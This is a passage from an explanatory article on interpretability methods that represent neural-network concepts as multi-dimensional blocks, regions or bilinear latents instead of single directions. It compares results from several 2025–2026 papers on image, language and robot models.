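bits to name the active blocks + bits for the numbers inside them + bits for the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

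Specifying blocks takes fewer bits than specifying each of their directions separately. Picking 32 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits. If each block has three directions, an autoencoder that has to specify the same 96 directions separately, out of 24,576, needs about 902 bits.

The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions in the Grassmannian version and one to three in the vanilla version, so single directions did best in some vanilla settings. Description lengths near the minimum differed slightly, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general trend.

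The saving on names also can't explain the plotted curves, because each curve fixes the number of blocks and the number of active blocks while the blocks grow, so naming them takes the same number of bits throughout. The descriptions must get shorter because the remaining error shrinks, which saves more bits than sending the extra numbers adds. This is still an advantage, but the curves don't directly compare blocks with an autoencoder that has the same total number of directions.

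The paper then gave each block 16 directions and measured how many it used. The average was between two and four, and the paper concludes that most visual concepts have about three dimensions. It measured this with the stable rank, usually the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, which gives little weight to weaker directions. In the curve block, the first wave has 59 per cent of the variance, or about 29.5 per cent in each of two directions if its loop is round. The stable rank would then be about 3.4, although the first three waves take up six dimensions.

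Effective rank, another measure in the same paper, gives more weight to weaker directions. By that measure, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 10 of their 16 dimensions, while the Group Lasso blocks used fewer than three. "Two to four" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many directions dominate a block, but not of how many are needed to represent the concept. By both measures, the average is well above one, which is evidence against treating every visual concept as a single direction.

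Some of the blocks respond to physical properties of a scene. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun, and found one block that tracked how brightly the object was lit and another that tracked its shadow, whatever the object was. The first block's norm followed the brightness, and since a norm is a single number, one graded latent could in principle do the same, though they may be right in saying that an autoencoder would split lighting into many directions.

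### Moving around inside a block

Fel and colleagues tested steering, but not description length, on Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and set the "pretzel" block to different positions that real activations had occupied. The resulting pretzels had different twists and braids. In a similar experiment with hats, the brim and crown changed gradually across a grid of positions. These pictures suggest that positions inside a block affect the image, but the researchers didn't compare the results numerically with steering by ordinary latents.

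*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has such a comparison. The researchers told a model that controls a robot arm to pick up one of two objects, then changed a few blocks or latents to make it reach for the other. Each block had three directions. The percentages are the effect of these changes relative to the effect of swapping in the whole activation from a run with the other target.

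| What the researchers changed | Blocks | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.2 blocks, 84% | 3.5 latents, 82% |
| The objects in the image | 20.4 blocks, 85% | 36.3 latents, 97% |
| The target position | 1 block, 99.7% | 1 latent, 98% |

It took about 20 blocks to do the work of 36 latents, but each block contains three numbers, so the blocks used more numbers in total (about 61, compared with 36). Blocks also worked less well on new scenes. They did better when a real robot carried out the whole task with a changed word. With blocks, the robot put the substituted object in the basket in 93 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 75 per cent with latents.

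The position result is the most surprising, since a single latent handled a continuous variable almost perfectly. However, the test had only two targets, so a latent could pass by pushing the arm from left to right even if it couldn't stop the arm halfway. According to the paper, blocks are not better in every case.

### One region or several blocks?

An older statistical method, the mixture of factor analysers, gives each unit a location as well as a space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It covers activation space with up to 32,000 overlapping regions, each a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and ten directions W in which activations mainly vary. An activation in one region is approximately

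x ≈ μ + Wz

where z is a list of ten numbers. One region in Llama is centred on the word "National". Moving an activation towards its centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association", and moving along particular directions inside it promotes words about sport or about government.

This method beat sparse autoencoders by 4 to 14 percentage points in all six comparisons on a test of whether researchers can isolate and change a fact, such as the continent a place is in. The centres alone were enough for these facts, but accuracy in Gemma on another variable, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, fell from 80 to 39 per cent without the directions inside the regions. Information can therefore depend on an activation's position within a region as well as on which region it is in.

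But regions can divide a continuous concept just as latents do. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20 per cent with all three. A reader may therefore have to work out which regions belong together, as with latents.

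Mixtures also have trouble when an activation contains several features. A mixture treats each activation as coming from one region, and takes a weighted average when the region is uncertain. If colour and temperature each need ten regions and can occur in any combination, a mixture might need 100 regions, while a sum of blocks needs only two. On the artificial data of Fel and colleagues, the mixture scored 0.38. When they kept its directions but added several regions together, the score rose to 0.88.

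This is a fair criticism if networks add features together, as the artificial data did. It's less clear that the criticism is decisive for language models, where Shafran and colleagues steered more successfully with the centres than with latents in most settings. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the approach to models that process both text and images.

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026, lies somewhere between the two. Its small networks, called experts, each compress the activation to a few numbers, and the experts whose numbers have the largest norms contribute to the reconstruction. SMixAE can therefore add several contributions, but its encoder weakens negative values in an early step. Fel and colleagues removed that step and selected experts separately for each activation, and SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show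 how much weakening the negative values had mattered.

### Latents that respond to a whole circle

Bilinear autoencoders keep one number per latent but change what it measures. An ordinary latent uses a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use squares of such sums. For instance, a latent might compute

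z = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, have length one and lie in the plane of a circle, z equals 1 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. One latent can therefore respond equally to all the days of the week. Because its value is the same for each day, a researcher has to project the activation onto w₁ and w₂ to find which day it represents. The squares also make x and −x indistinguishable. If a network stored cold and hot in opposite directions from the origin, this latent would have the same value for both.

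Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on a small Qwen 3.5 model. In one version, each latent could combine only a few squares, and most latents needed no more than five dimensions. In one latent that responds to "drug", the word lay between coffee, smoking and alcohol, while another had separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.". Without the limit, most latents used many dimensions. The low-dimensional shapes therefore depend partly on a constraint the researchers imposed.

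Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall space agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. This fits the idea that several dictionaries can describe the same structure, although any two autoencoders that reconstruct well will probably preserve mostly the same directions. They leave causal tests to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the model uses these shapes.

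### Decomposing the weights

All these methods describe activations, which can have structure that the network never uses. Another approach, which Fel and colleagues mention as a separate line of work at Goodfire, decomposes the network's weights. It tries to write them as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. In the thought experiment about drawing animals, the weights of the second half act on size, furriness and tail length, so this approach might find those variables even if every request named a type of animal.

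Splitting a weight matrix into parts still leaves researchers with the problem of choosing units. The simplest part reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The boundary heads rotate a circle to compare a character count with a line width. A rotation in a plane needs two of these simple parts, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane gives a valid way to split it. A larger part could hold the whole rotation, but then researchers have to decide how large a part can be.

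### What the researcher still chooses

Block methods have the same difficulty with size. Blocks with three directions would have to split the six-dimensional curve for character counts between at least two blocks, while blocks with 16 might combine unrelated features. Suppose "dog" and "young" often occur together and end up in one block. The block has no preferred axes, so it doesn't show that these are two features, and a reader might mistake them for one continuous feature with meaningless intermediate values. A block can therefore merge features that are separate in the network, which is the opposite of the error an autoencoder can make by splitting one feature into several. Researchers would have to test each block, for example with the reducibility test that Engels and colleagues applied to clusters of latents.

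*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that estimates a manifold's dimension from the data, and reports accurate estimates. Most block methods still use the same size for every block.

Using a block also assumes a flat space in which every position is allowed. Such a space can still represent discrete structure. Seven separate clusters fit in a plane as easily as a smooth circle does, and a researcher who plots the points can see the gaps. But a curve may bend through dozens of dimensions even when a single number is enough to locate any point on it, and no small block can hold such a curve.

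The evidence for language is also thinner than for vision. Images show a world in which position, lighting and angle vary smoothly, while text comes in separate words. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, much as single directions fit curves poorly. In the robot model, whose inputs include images and text, the average stable rank in blocks of 16 was about 5.3, so the figure of two to four doesn't seem to be a general rule.

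Positions inside a block can be continuous, but the block itself is usually either on or off. Suppose only one block can be active, and the two largest have norms of 4.1 and 4.0. A tiny change in the activation can reverse their order, so that a contribution of length about 4 vanishes and another appears. The Group Lasso version avoids this jump because a block that has just passed its threshold contributes almost nothing. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) points out that bilinear latents have no sharp boundary between active and inactive, so a reader has to decide how weak a latent must be before it can be ignored.
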